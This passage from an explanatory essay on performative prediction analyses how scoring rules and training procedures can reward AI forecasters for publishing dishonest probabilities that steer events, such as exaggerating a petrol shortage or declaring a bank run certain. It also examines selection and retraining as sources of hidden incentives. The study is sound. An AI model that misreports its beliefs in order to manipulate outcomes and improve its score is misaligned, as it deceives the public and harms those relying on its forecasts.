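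When the honest report is 50%, 2r* − 1 is zero and the forecaster has nothing to gain from moving. Otherwise the direction depends on the sign of the slope. A positive slope (a self-fulfilling forecast) pushes the best report towards the nearer extreme, and a negative slope (a self-defeating one) pulls it towards 50%. The table applies the formula to the examples of petrol, traffic and disease, and to a second petrol town with better deliveries:

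| Event | Slope | Honest report | Report with best Brier score | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol shortage | 0.3 | 70% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Petrol shortage, better deliveries | 0.3 | 30% | 15% | 25.5% |
| Traffic jam | −0.5 | 60% | 57.5% | 61.3% |
| Disease outbreak | −0.6 | 25% | 31.8% | 20.9% |

The traffic forecaster understates the danger of a jam so that more drivers take the road and make a jam more likely. The disease forecaster exaggerates the risk of an outbreak so that more people get vaccinated. Its false report prevents about four outbreaks in every 100 cases. A well-meaning forecaster might also want that, but here the benefit is accidental. In all four rows, the event's chance moves further from 50%, which improves the Brier score equally whether it means more shortages or fewer.

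The distortion grows quickly with the slope. If the honest report stays at 70%, the best report is 72.5% for a slope of 0.1, about 77% for 0.2, 85% for 0.3 and 100% for 0.4. Once the slope reaches one half, the curve no longer has a lowest point in the middle, so the best report is 0% or 100% unless the honest report is exactly 50% and the slope exactly one half. Towns with nearly the same honest report can then end up with very different chances of a shortage. With a slope of 0.5 and an honest report of 51%, the forecaster does best by publishing 100%, which raises the chance of a shortage to 75.5%. If the honest report is 49%, it does best by publishing 0%, which lowers the chance to 24.5%.

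But a forecaster that keeps publishing 0% and 100% may not be steering. Lee and colleagues warn that language models rewarded for matching outcomes can drift towards these extremes after enough training, even on past events. They think this probably means the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

### Would another proper score help?

The logarithmic score reduces the problem in the petrol town but doesn't remove it. Under this score, the best report is about 79%, and the chance of a shortage rises to about 73%. The forecast is off by 6.6 points, compared with 10.5 under the Brier score. MacKay explains that the logarithmic score penalizes misstatements more heavily towards 0 and 1, which discourages exaggeration.

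Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem entirely. For any such rule and any honest report strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that report is the only fixed point, yet a different report has a better expected score. The slope of this function can be below 1, so the proof doesn't depend on readers who overreact.

A score can't reward knowledge without also rewarding predictability. Suppose an event's chance is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. A forecaster that can tell which should score better on average by publishing 20% or 80% accordingly than by always publishing 50%, since otherwise it has no incentive to reveal what it knows. So an honest report of at least one of 20% and 80% must have a better expected score than an honest report of 50%. The same argument applies to any probability between two others, so honest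 reports can't all have the same expected score under a strictly proper rule.

In a town where any published probability r becomes the event's actual chance, f(r) = r and every report is honest, but the forecaster prefers the reports that score better. Tilting the line slightly around 0.6, to f(r) = 0.09 + 0.85r, makes 0.6 the only honest report. Its expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. Publishing 1 makes the chance 0.94 and has an expected score of 0.06. This report is false by six percentage points, but it scores better because it makes the event much easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues' proof uses the same method for any strictly proper rule, since a small enough tilt can't cancel the advantage that the better-scoring report had before.

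To find out how common such cases are, Oesterheld and colleagues considered response functions drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves. They proved that, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report for the score. For the Brier score, we can see why by moving the report slightly away from a fixed point. The error hardly changes, because it is at its minimum there. The honest report can be the best one only if the uncertainty hardly changes either, which requires the honest report to be exactly 50% or the curve to be level at that point. A randomly drawn smooth curve almost never has a fixed point that meets either condition.

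The theorem's assumptions exclude any random process with a real chance of producing a flat response, where the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as with a forecast of July's temperature. Honesty is still the best policy in those cases. The theorem also counts every departure from honesty, even one of a thousandth of a percentage point, so we can't use it to judge how far a typical report is from the truth.

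Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for forecasts that give a separate probability for each action people might take. A forecaster can similarly gain by leading people to choose the action whose result is easiest to predict.

### How inaccurate can the best report be?

For the Brier score, the inaccuracy has a simple form. Whenever the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1,

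r − f(r) = slope × (r − 0.5),

where the slope is that of f at r. In the petrol town this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. No report is more than 50 points from 50%, so the inaccuracy can never exceed half the steepest slope. Readers whose response has a slope of at most 0.1 can therefore be sure that a score-seeking forecaster's number is within five points of the resulting chance. For a slope of 0.3, the limit is 15 points.

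Oesterheld and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for scoring rules in general. The bound is the slope times the forecaster's stake in the outcome, divided by the sharpness of the penalty for misreporting. For the logarithmic score, it is about 0.22 times the slope instead of 0.5 times, or 6.7 points for a slope of 0.3. Some specially designed rules do even better for yes-or-no questions but have drawbacks.

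These bounds limit the gap between the published probability and the chance it produces, but the published probability can be much further from the honest one, the fixed point. If the slope never exceeds some number below 1, Oesterheld and colleagues show that this second gap is at most the first bound divided by 1 minus that number. In the petrol town, that limit is 21 points and the actual gap is 15. As the slope approaches 1, the second bound becomes useless.

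Their proof uses an example in which the only fixed point is 80%. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the event's chance is 2.4%. The chance then rises almost point for point with the forecast until both reach 80%, and stays at 80% for any higher forecast. The honest report, 80%, has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Publishing 0% gives a better (lower) score of 0.024, so a forecaster that optimizes its score publishes 0%. That forecast is 80 points from the honest one but only 2.4 points from the resulting chance. Comparing such forecasts with outcomes would therefore reveal almost nothing wrong, even though publishing 0% instead of 80% made a likely event very unlikely. In the reversed example, the honest report is 20%, but the forecaster publishes 100%, which makes the event 97.6% likely.

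A forecaster can have a lot of influence even when the gap between its forecasts and the outcomes is small. When the response to a forecast follows a straight line, the worst-case inaccuracy under the Brier score rises with the slope to 25 points at a slope of one half, and then falls. At a slope of 0.9, the inaccuracy is at most five points, but the published number can be almost 50 points from the honest one.

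Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes to see how large the misreports might be when there are more than two. They built each response function from five random sets of probabilities. Each set gave the outcomes' chances if the forecaster declared a particular one certain, and any other forecast produced a weighted average of the five sets. They generated 1,000 functions and dropped 52 whose computation took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

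The forecasts with the best Brier scores had an average inaccuracy of 0.100. Inaccuracy here is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps across all five probabilities. For example, a forecast that is seven percentage points too high on one outcome, seven too low on another and exact on the rest has an inaccuracy of about 0.10. The inaccuracy was below 0.076 in half of the cases and above 0.138 in a quarter. The forecasts' average distance from the honest forecast was larger, at 0.152.

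Reports tended to be less accurate when influence was stronger, but the correlation was only 0.31. Inaccuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes the same chance. This matches the pattern for yes-or-no questions, where a forecaster whose honest report is 50% has little to gain by reporting a different number unless the slope is steep.

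The simulations show that large misreports don't require a carefully constructed response function. But the simulations are a poor guide to the size of misreports in practice, because the random functions gave the forecaster a great deal of influence. Oesterheld and colleagues' fitted line implies that the strongest influence of the forecast on the outcome, the equivalent of the slope, averaged about 0.56. That is nearly twice the slope invented for the petrol town, and the few studies of real forecasts give no reason to expect so much influence. The simulations are also simplified in that the forecaster knows its response function exactly and every response is linear. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the setting as a toy model.

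### Choosing among several correct forecasts

The newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9), can honestly report 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The error is zero at all three, so the expected Brier score depends only on the uncertainty. It is 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the score gives the AI a reason to avoid 0.6 but no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9.

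The tie is a coincidence, and breaking it doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the lowest fixed point were 0.2 instead of 0.1. The honest reports of 0.2 and 0.9 would then score 0.16 and 0.09, so the AI would do better by publishing 90%. It would steer the bank towards failure, although a forecast of 20% would have been equally accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no question, any strictly proper rule makes either the lowest or the highest fixed point the best-scoring honest report. The Brier score favours whichever is further from 50%, and other rules can favour "yes" or "no".

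So far the AI has chosen only among honest reports, but a false report can earn a better score. If the newspaper declares a run certain, the chance of one is f(1) = 0.946 and the expected score is 0.054, which is better than the 0.09 for either 0.1 or 0.9. The best reassuring report is about 3%, which makes the chance of a run about 8% and scores 0.078. A forecaster that aims only to minimize its expected Brier score therefore reports that a run is certain.

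This result depends on details of the depositors' behaviour that have little to do with whether the bank is sound. If the middle fixed point moves from 0.6 to 0.4 and the other two stay the same, the response function becomes the mirror image of the original. The best report is then 0%, and the chance of a run falls to 5.4%. The AI now prevents a run instead of causing one, although 0.1 and 0.9 are still correct forecasts with equal scores.

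*Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises this as a general concern about AI systems built only to answer questions. If developers grade such a system on predictive accuracy, it has an incentive to give answers that make the world more predictable. This can be dangerous even if the answers don't end up at a fixed point. The bank example shows the danger on a small scale, because a failed bank is as predictable as a safe one.

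Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using systems that report fixed points only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. This precaution would rule out the bank question. It would not be enough for a system that maximises its score, because the petrol town has only one fixed point, at 70%, and such a system would still publish 85%.

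## Does training an AI forecaster produce honest reports or steering?

In the petrol town, a forecaster that maximises its score publishes 85% and an honest one publishes 70%. Developers choose a training procedure, which changes a model step by step to improve its score, and which of these forecasters they get depends on how the procedure compares reports. If it grades two reports against the same outcome, the one closer to the true chance scores better on average. But if it grades each report against the outcome that followed its own publication, a less accurate report can score better by making the event easier to predict.

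### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave formal definitions of stability and optimality. These cover any predictive model whose use changes the data, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once the model is in use, people react to it and produce data Z with a distribution D(θ). The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts those data. The performatively optimal model is

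θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ),

and a performatively stable model satisfies

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ_PS).

A stable model performs better than any alternative would on the data that the stable model produced, while the optimal model performs best when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX. The actual chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is how much the feature affects that chance, and ε is how much the forecast affects it. Under the squared loss (the Brier score), if the forecast has no influence (ε = 0), the best θ is μ. If it has some influence, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

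With μ = 0.14 and ε = 0.3, the coin example matches the petrol example. Let X be +1 in the original town and −1 in the town with better deliveries. The stable θ is 0.2, so the model publishes 70% in the original town and 30% in the other, and both reports are honest. Raising this single parameter to its optimal value of 0.35 exaggerates both forecasts, to 85% and 15%.

When a forecaster reports a single probability and is scored by a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are the honest ones. If the event's chance is held fixed at f(r), the chance that results from publishing r, then the report with the best expected score is f(r), so r is stable exactly when it equals f(r).

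A developer can check stability by looking at one model and the data it produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimality is much harder to confirm, because the developer would have to know how every other model would have done on the data it would have produced. This also makes an optimal model harder to find by trial and error.

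### Repeated retraining

When a model's accuracy slips, developers often collect new data and fit the model again. Perdomo and colleagues study what happens if they keep doing this. Each new model minimises the loss on the data that the previous one produced:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ_t).

Under the Brier score, the single probability that best fits a large batch of outcomes is the event's frequency in that batch, so the rule becomes r_(t+1) = f(r_t).

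Suppose a developer publishes 50% in many places like the petrol town, and the stations run dry in 64% of them. The developer refits the model to these outcomes, the new model publishes 64%, and the stations run dry in 68.2% of the next batch. The following models publish 68.2%, 69.5% and 69.8%. The distance from the honest report of 70% shrinks from 20 points to 6, then 1.8, then 0.5. Each round leaves 30% of the previous distance because the slope of f is 0.3.

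Retraining also undoes steering. If the first model publishes 85%, shortages occur in 74.5% of towns, and successive retrained models publish 74.5%, 71.4% and 70.4%. The forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's argument has to know the response function, but here neither the developer nor the model does, because retraining corrects the forecast using the outcomes.

The table follows the published probability through four rounds in this and earlier examples:

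| Event | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol shortage | 50% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.8% | 70% |
| Petrol shortage | 85% | 74.5% | 71.4% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 70% |
| Traffic jam | 90% | 45.0% | 67.5% | 56.3% | 61.9% | 60% |
| Bank run | 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 41.0% | 36.7% | 10% |
| Bank run | 70% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 90% |

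With retraining, the traffic forecast overshoots each time because drivers react against it, but the errors get smaller. The bank forecast has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining moves it to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. A model first trained on years with many bank failures could start above 60% and end up at a correct forecast of 90%. With data from calmer years, the same procedure would lead to a correct forecast of 10% for the same bank.

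Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this procedure because it doesn't choose among fixed points to pursue a goal. But what happens to the depositors then depends on which data the developer happened to start with.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, and β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. The number γ is the loss function's minimum curvature, which measures how clearly it singles out one best model. People's reactions must be weak compared with this curvature. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

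For a single probability scored with the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of f always stays strictly between −1 and 1. The petrol and traffic examples meet this condition, but the bank example doesn't, because the slope of f is about 1.2 at 60%.

If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, as it does for the bank, or it may never settle. Suppose drivers avoided the road so readily that a forecast of r made the chance of a jam 1 − r. A forecast of 90% would produce a 10% chance, the retrained model would publish 10%, and the chance would return to 90%. The forecasts would alternate between 90% and 10% forever, even though a forecast of 50% would be honest. Smaller steps would help in this case. If each new model moved only a quarter of the way towards the latest frequency, the forecasts would go from 90% to 70%, 60% and 55%, approaching 50%.

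Smaller steps can't produce an honest fixed report if none exists. Perdomo and colleagues give an example like the Covid-19 case, in which the event never happens after a forecast of at least one half and always happens after a lower one. Retraining then produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

Perdomo's later paper handles such jumps with an older algorithm. Before each forecast, the algorithm adds up its past errors for each number it could publish, giving more weight to errors on similar questions and on forecasts close to that number. If earlier forecasts near 60% were too low on balance, it tries a higher number. It publishes a number at which the weighted errors cancel, or 0 or 1 if there is none. Perdomo then builds a forecaster that picks at random among the rules the algorithm used along the way. He proves that forecasts which pass suitable calibration tests are stable, and concludes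 that methods of this kind naturally lead to stability, not optimality.

### What a training step compares

Developers usually train neural networks in many small steps. At each step, a program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the parameters changed slightly, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Under the Brier score with the chance held at f(r), the gradient for a published probability is

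2(r − f(r)).

It is zero when the report is honest. If the program also allowed for the effect of the report on the event, the gradient would be

2(r − f(r)) + f′(r)(1 − 2r),

where f′(r) is the slope of f. In the petrol town at r = 0.70, the part before the plus sign is zero, but the influence term is 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. The score would therefore improve if the report went up. At 0.85 the two parts are 0.21 and −0.21, so they cancel and the report stays there.

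Ordinary gradient training leaves out the influence term because it treats the recorded outcomes as given and has no formula for how readers would have reacted to a different probability. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated gradient steps on fresh data also converge to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough.

Reinforcement learning can include the influence term without a formula for f. The model tries different reports, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce reports like those that received higher rewards. Suppose it reports 70% in half of a large set of petrol towns and 85% in the other half, and the developer publishes every report. The average Brier scores are 0.210 for 70% and 0.201 for 85%. Lower scores are better, so training makes the model more likely to report 85%.

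Now suppose the model makes both attempts for the same town, the developer publishes only one, and both are scored on what happens there. If the developer publishes 70%, the expected scores are 0.210 for the 70% attempt and 0.233 for the 85% attempt. If the developer publishes 85%, the scores are 0.192 and 0.201, respectively. The 70% attempt scores better either way, because both attempts benefit equally from the more predictable event.

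A similar choice affects methods that minimise *regret*, the gap between a forecaster's total score and the score of the best alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues grade the alternatives on the outcomes that actually happened, and prove that low regret then goes together with accurate forecasts. They contrast this with earlier work in which low-regret methods lead to performatively optimal predictions. Knowing that a method minimises regret is therefore not enough to tell whether it rewards steering.

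### How developers train language-model forecasters

Most published methods use questions whose answers are already known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, and gave the model news articles from before the prediction date. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a reward based on the Brier score. Their model searches the web for its own evidence, but filters restrict it to information from before each question's cutoff date. In both projects, the events were over before the model forecast them, so it could not steer them.

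Developers have reason to move to live questions because a model can't look up or remember an answer that doesn't exist yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on them every day. It collects an average of about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps around 500. One question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be 84–85°F. The model searches for evidence and makes its forecasts at 20:00. The system stores them, looks up the answers at 20:30 the next day, and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

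FutureWorld lets a model make several attempts at a question, all scored against the same outcome. If a company published such forecasts, training that compared only attempts at the same question would still favour those closest to the event's probability after publication. Comparing rewards across questions would bring back the incentive to steer, because a published report that made its event more predictable would raise the rewards for every attempt at that question, including the published one.

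Some developers reward a forecaster for matching market prices instead of outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) explains that prices provide more frequent feedback but also contain traders' errors. A widely followed forecaster would create another problem, because its reports would move the price. Suppose traders believe that an event has a 60% chance but set the price halfway between 60% and the forecaster's number. The forecaster can then match the price only by publishing 60%, even if it has good evidence for 80%. If traders set the price at the forecaster's number, any report would match it, and the reward would no longer depend on the event.

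Developers can also add parts to a forecasting system after training the language model. In Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), *AIA Forecaster*, several AI agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent looks into their disagreements. A statistical correction then moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge and may give 60% to an event with an 85% chance. In the petrol town, a correction that was too strong could turn an honest 70% into 85% without any steering. Repeatedly refitting the correction to the outcomes of published forecasts would be a form of retraining and would tend to bring the number back towards 70%.

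The reported gains in accuracy and calibration come from events that the models' forecasts had little or no chance to affect, so we can't tell from them whether these methods would produce steering.

### Selecting the best-scoring model

Even if each model is trained without regard to its influence on people, a developer can reward steering by comparing the finished models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this in simple simulations. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if a learning system behaves as though it didn't exist, and *revealed* if the system would learn to follow it given enough ability and training.

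In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random quantities that both averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. With ordinary gradient training, the learners almost never took advantage of this. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side using the same measure of accuracy, adding only a selection step. At regular intervals, this step replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varied their training settings. In large populations, learners then often gave the inaccurate prediction that made later ones easier.

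Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. The simulation assumes that recommendations influence users, so it can't be used to estimate how large such effects are in real services.

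Another of their tests shows that influence can affect learning even without selection. An agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward in the next round, and the learning method was supposed to count only the immediate reward. Yet in three of five runs of one common method, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Its current and previous moves were usually the same, so the method credited the current move with rewards that came from the previous one. If a forecaster publishes a similar number about the same bank every day, its training might likewise credit today's report with the predictability that yesterday's report created.

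Selecting forecasters by live score is most dangerous where forecasts strongly influence events, because fewer results are then needed to notice the advantage of steering. In the petrol town, a developer would need about 6,000 results for each model to notice it, so selection among a few models would mostly reward luck. With a slope of 0.5 and the same honest report of 70%, the best-scoring report is 100%, which raises the chance of a shortage to 85% and improves the expected score from 0.21 to 0.15. The developer would then need results from only about 180 towns for each model.

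Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each inherits conditions another created. This nearly removed the problem in most of their small tests but did not work well for the news service. It would not help in the petrol town, because a forecast there affects the outcome it is scored on, so the model benefits before the developer can move it.

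Selecting a forecaster by profit also favors versions whose forecasts prompt profitable reactions. A company that keeps the version that earns the most from advertising may select one that exaggerates dangers, even if every version's training rewarded honest reports.

### Is a stable forecast good enough?

A stable model can score very poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all the available models, by an arbitrarily large margin. This happens in their construction when ε is greater than γ/(2β). Retraining converges whenever ε is less than γ/β, so in these cases it converges to the worst model when ε is between the two limits.

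The same thing can happen with a probability forecast. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.1 + 0.8r, where r is the published probability. The only honest report is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Every other report scores better, and the best are 0% and 100%, which both score 0.10. Yet with repeated retraining, a forecaster that starts at 90% would move to 82%, then 75.6%, and eventually to 50%.

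This objection is strong if the aim is a low loss, but weaker if the aim is to inform readers, since the 50% forecast is exactly right and scores poorly only because the event is uncertain. A better score also doesn't necessarily mean a better result for the public, as in the bank example.

Perdomo's later paper gives an example in which the forecasts also pass demanding tests. The chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated. A test that uses both the forecasts and the outcomes can hardly tell the real outcomes from ones a computer drew at random using the forecast probabilities, unless it can distinguish 50% from the number just above it.

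The forecaster's own forecasts keep the event close to a coin toss, though an observer might conclude that nobody could predict it better. If the forecaster published 0% or 100% instead, the outcome would match the forecast 99% of the time, and the expected Brier score would fall from about 0.25 to 0.01.

Retraining can preserve a harmful forecast for the same reason. In the hospital example, where doctors stop treatment after an 80% forecast, a developer who refits the model to the resulting deaths gets 80% again. The data don't show that half of the patients would have survived if the model had published 50%.

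Miller and colleagues instead recommend that a developer first estimate how people respond to different models, then choose the model with the lowest loss after people have responded to it. This is sensible for some private decisions, where a firm wants its model to perform well and nobody relies on the stated probability. But a developer who applied the same method to a public forecaster, with the Brier score as its loss, would estimate the petrol town's slope and choose a forecaster that publishes 85%. Developers could therefore build a steering forecaster by following standard advice on reducing prediction error.

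### From past questions to live readers

It is an open question whether a model trained on past questions would consider its own influence after deployment. The model might learn to estimate the chance of an event as if nobody would read its forecast, to estimate the chance given that the forecast is published, or to choose the report with the best expected score. On a question about last year's events, all three habits produce the same number and earn the same reward, so training can't separate them, even though they lead to different forecasts after deployment.

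In the petrol town, honest reporting and maximising the score lead to different forecasts. Suppose the chance of a shortage would be 55% if the town read no forecast. A model that did not account for readers' reactions would publish 55%, and the chance would become 65.5%. An honest model that did account for them would publish 70%, and the chance would become 70%. A model that maximised its score would publish 85%, and the chance would become 74.5%. The first forecast would be 10.5 points too low and the third 10.5 points too high.

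A forecaster has to predict how readers will react to get the number right on its first attempt, and it could use the same knowledge to steer them. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about bank runs and panic buying, so a capable one could probably estimate the direction of the reaction without any live training. Whether it published the honest number would depend on what it had learned to aim for. Training on past questions never rewards a model for considering its audience, which is some reason to expect that it won't. But a model that had learned to pursue a good score in general might consider its audience anyway and publish 85%.

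Retraining on live outcomes could correct either error if the events were common and the procedure held outcomes fixed. But for a rare event such as the failure of a large bank, the developer may have only a few outcomes to learn from, and the first false forecast may already have caused harm.

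## Can a better scoring rule make honesty pay?

In the petrol town, a forecaster that maximises its Brier score publishes 85% instead of the honest 70%. Every strictly proper rule rewards similar misreporting for some response function. But a grader might find a rule that keeps the misreport very small, or a way of rewarding forecasters that isn't a proper scoring rule. Either would change only the grading, since the forecaster would still publish a single probability and the public would still react to it.

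### Fixed pay and fines

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an auditor who sometimes catches a forecaster misreporting, for example by obtaining its internal documents, and fines it. The auditor is more likely to catch a larger misreport. In a simple version, the expected fine is c(r − p)², where r is the reported probability, p is the event's chance before the announcement, and c sets the size of the fine.

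A large enough fine might seem to guarantee honesty. Chan proves that it never quite does if the forecaster also earns a strictly proper score, unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. In one of the paper's two models, the event's chance moves part of the way from p towards the forecast, so that f(r) = αr + (1 − α)p. The petrol town fits this model with p = 0.7 and α = 0.3. Under the Brier score, the best report is

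r = p + α(2p − 1) / (2c + 2 − 4α).

This gives 85% without a fine, about 74% if c is 1, and about 71% if c is 5. The forecaster always exaggerates a little, because the expected fine grows with the square of the misreport, so for a very small misreport it is smaller than the gain from steering.

Chan proposes dropping the score and paying the forecaster a fixed amount, minus any fine. Only the fine then depends on the report, so the forecaster does best by publishing p. The forecaster also gains nothing from making the event more predictable.

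The auditor has to recognise a false number, which is difficult. Chan acknowledges that setting the size of the fine requires some knowledge of p, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. An auditor who knew p would have little need for the forecaster. The scheme is more realistic if the auditor looks for evidence of what the forecaster believed, but Chan leaves open how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

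The auditor can also fine a forecaster for publishing a forecast that would prove correct, because the fine is based on p, the chance before publication. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the event's chance towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. After a forecast r is published, the chance becomes f(r) = 0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(r − 0.5)². If p is 90%, a forecaster that wants to avoid fines publishes 90%, and the chance falls to 64%. The only forecast that would still be correct after publication is about 78%, and the auditor would fine the forecaster for publishing it.

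### Exponential rules

The grader can instead keep a proper score but change how fast the forecaster's *stake* (its reward if the event happens minus its reward if it doesn't) rises with r. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, a best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = slope × stake / (rate at which the stake rises with r).

For the Brier score, the gap is the slope times (r − 0.5). To shrink the gap at every value of r, the grader needs a stake that rises quickly relative to its size.

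An exponential does this. If the stake is e^(Kr), it rises at the rate Ke^(Kr), so the gap is always the slope divided by K. Oesterheld and colleagues use such rules to prove that, for yes-or-no events, a grader can bring the best report as close as it likes to the resulting chance. One version pays

e^(Kr) × (1/K + 1 − r) if the event happens, and e^(Kr) × (1/K − r) if it doesn't.

The grader only needs to know a limit on how steep the response function is, not the function itself. If the slope never exceeds 0.3, setting K to 30 keeps the gap within one percentage point. If the limit is below 1, a large enough K also brings the report as close to the fixed point as the grader likes.

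The table shows what happens in the petrol town. Its last column compares the expected cost of the same misreport, in percentage points, when the true chance is two thirds and when it is one half:

| K | Published probability | Resulting chance | Cost at 2/3 relative to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.3% | 71.3% | 5 times |
| 30 | 71.4% | 70.4% | 148 times |
| 300 | 70.14% | 70.04% | 5 × 10²¹ times |

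The penalties become extremely uneven. With K at 30, if a five-point misreport costs a human expert one cent on average when the true chance is 10%, the same misreport costs about $265 million when the true chance is 90%. Paying the expert less overall doesn't help, because it shrinks both penalties by the same factor. Oesterheld and colleagues add that an AI model trained with such a rule may predict much worse near one half than near two thirds, since errors near one half hardly affect its score.

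A grader can avoid some of this imbalance by making the stake zero at 50% and letting it grow exponentially in both directions, for example with

stake = (e^(K(r − 0.5)) − e^(−K(r − 0.5))) / 2.

The gap still never exceeds the slope divided by K. When K is 30, the largest penalty for a small error between 10% and 90% is about 81,000 times the smallest, compared with 26 billion times under the original rule.

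But no proper rule avoids the problem entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties must grow exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks, even if we consider only mid-range probabilities. For slopes up to 0.3, a gap of at most 0.1 points and true chances between 25% and 75%, their formula gives a ratio of at least 23,000. For a gap of one point, it gives a number below 1, which is no constraint because the ratio is always at least 1. A rule with a practical ratio may therefore be able to keep the gap to one point, but not to 0.1 points.

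Exponential rules also leave the forecaster with a strong preference among fixed points. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a forecaster graded by the original exponential rule with K at 30 publishes about 94%, and the chance of a run is then 92%. If the grader applies the same rule to the event "no run", the forecaster puts the chance of a run at about 8%, and the actual chance is 9%. Both forecasts are within two points of the resulting chance, but whether a run is likely depends on which outcome the grader counted as "yes".

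A grader who knew which outcome was harmful could choose the version of the scoring rule that favours the safer fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues think favouring one fixed point may be a defect, because the forecaster still has a strong incentive to do something other than report honestly, even if it can do both.

### Three or more outcomes

The method fails once a forecast covers more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for three outcomes and any given limit on the forecast's influence, there is some inaccuracy that no proper scoring rule can rule out.

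In an election with candidates A, B and C, a grader might apply an exponential rule to A's chance and ignore how the forecast divides the rest between B and C. The forecaster can then misstate B's and C's chances without penalty. If moving ten percentage points from B to C leads some of B's supporters to switch to A, A becomes more likely to win. The forecaster can then raise A's published probability to match and improve its score.

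The grader therefore has to penalise false statements about B and C as well. A triangle containing all possible forecasts, with one corner for each candidate's certain victory, helps show why a scoring rule can fail to make this penalty strong enough everywhere. If we plot the expected score of an honest report as the height above each point, a strictly proper rule produces a surface that curves upwards like a bowl. Its contour lines join forecasts whose honest reports have the same expected score.

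Suppose the forecaster moves its report a short way along a contour, and voters' reactions push the actual chances uphill. The penalty for the false report is roughly the stake times the distance moved times the angle the contour turns over that distance. The gain is roughly the stake times the distance times the strength of the reaction. Making the bowl steeper doesn't help, because it increases both in the same proportion. Some contour must enclose a fairly large part of the triangle, so it has short stretches that hardly turn, and on those the gain exceeds the penalty.

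A yes-or-no forecast is a single probability, so a false report can only move it up or down the curve, not sideways. An exponential rule can make the penalty for such a move large compared with the stake.

Splitting the election into separate yes-or-no questions doesn't solve the problem if one forecaster answers them all consistently and is scored on the total. The total is a proper scoring rule for the three-way forecast, so the theorem still applies. The theorem also applies to forecasts of prices or death tolls, which have many possible outcomes.

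However, the proof guarantees only a small inaccuracy. For a maximum slope of 0.3, the construction forces a gap of about 0.0035, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Under the same slope limit, the Brier score guarantees a gap of at most 0.245. The gap for the best achievable rule lies between these figures, so the theorem rules out perfect accuracy but doesn't show that large errors are unavoidable.

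### Responses that jump

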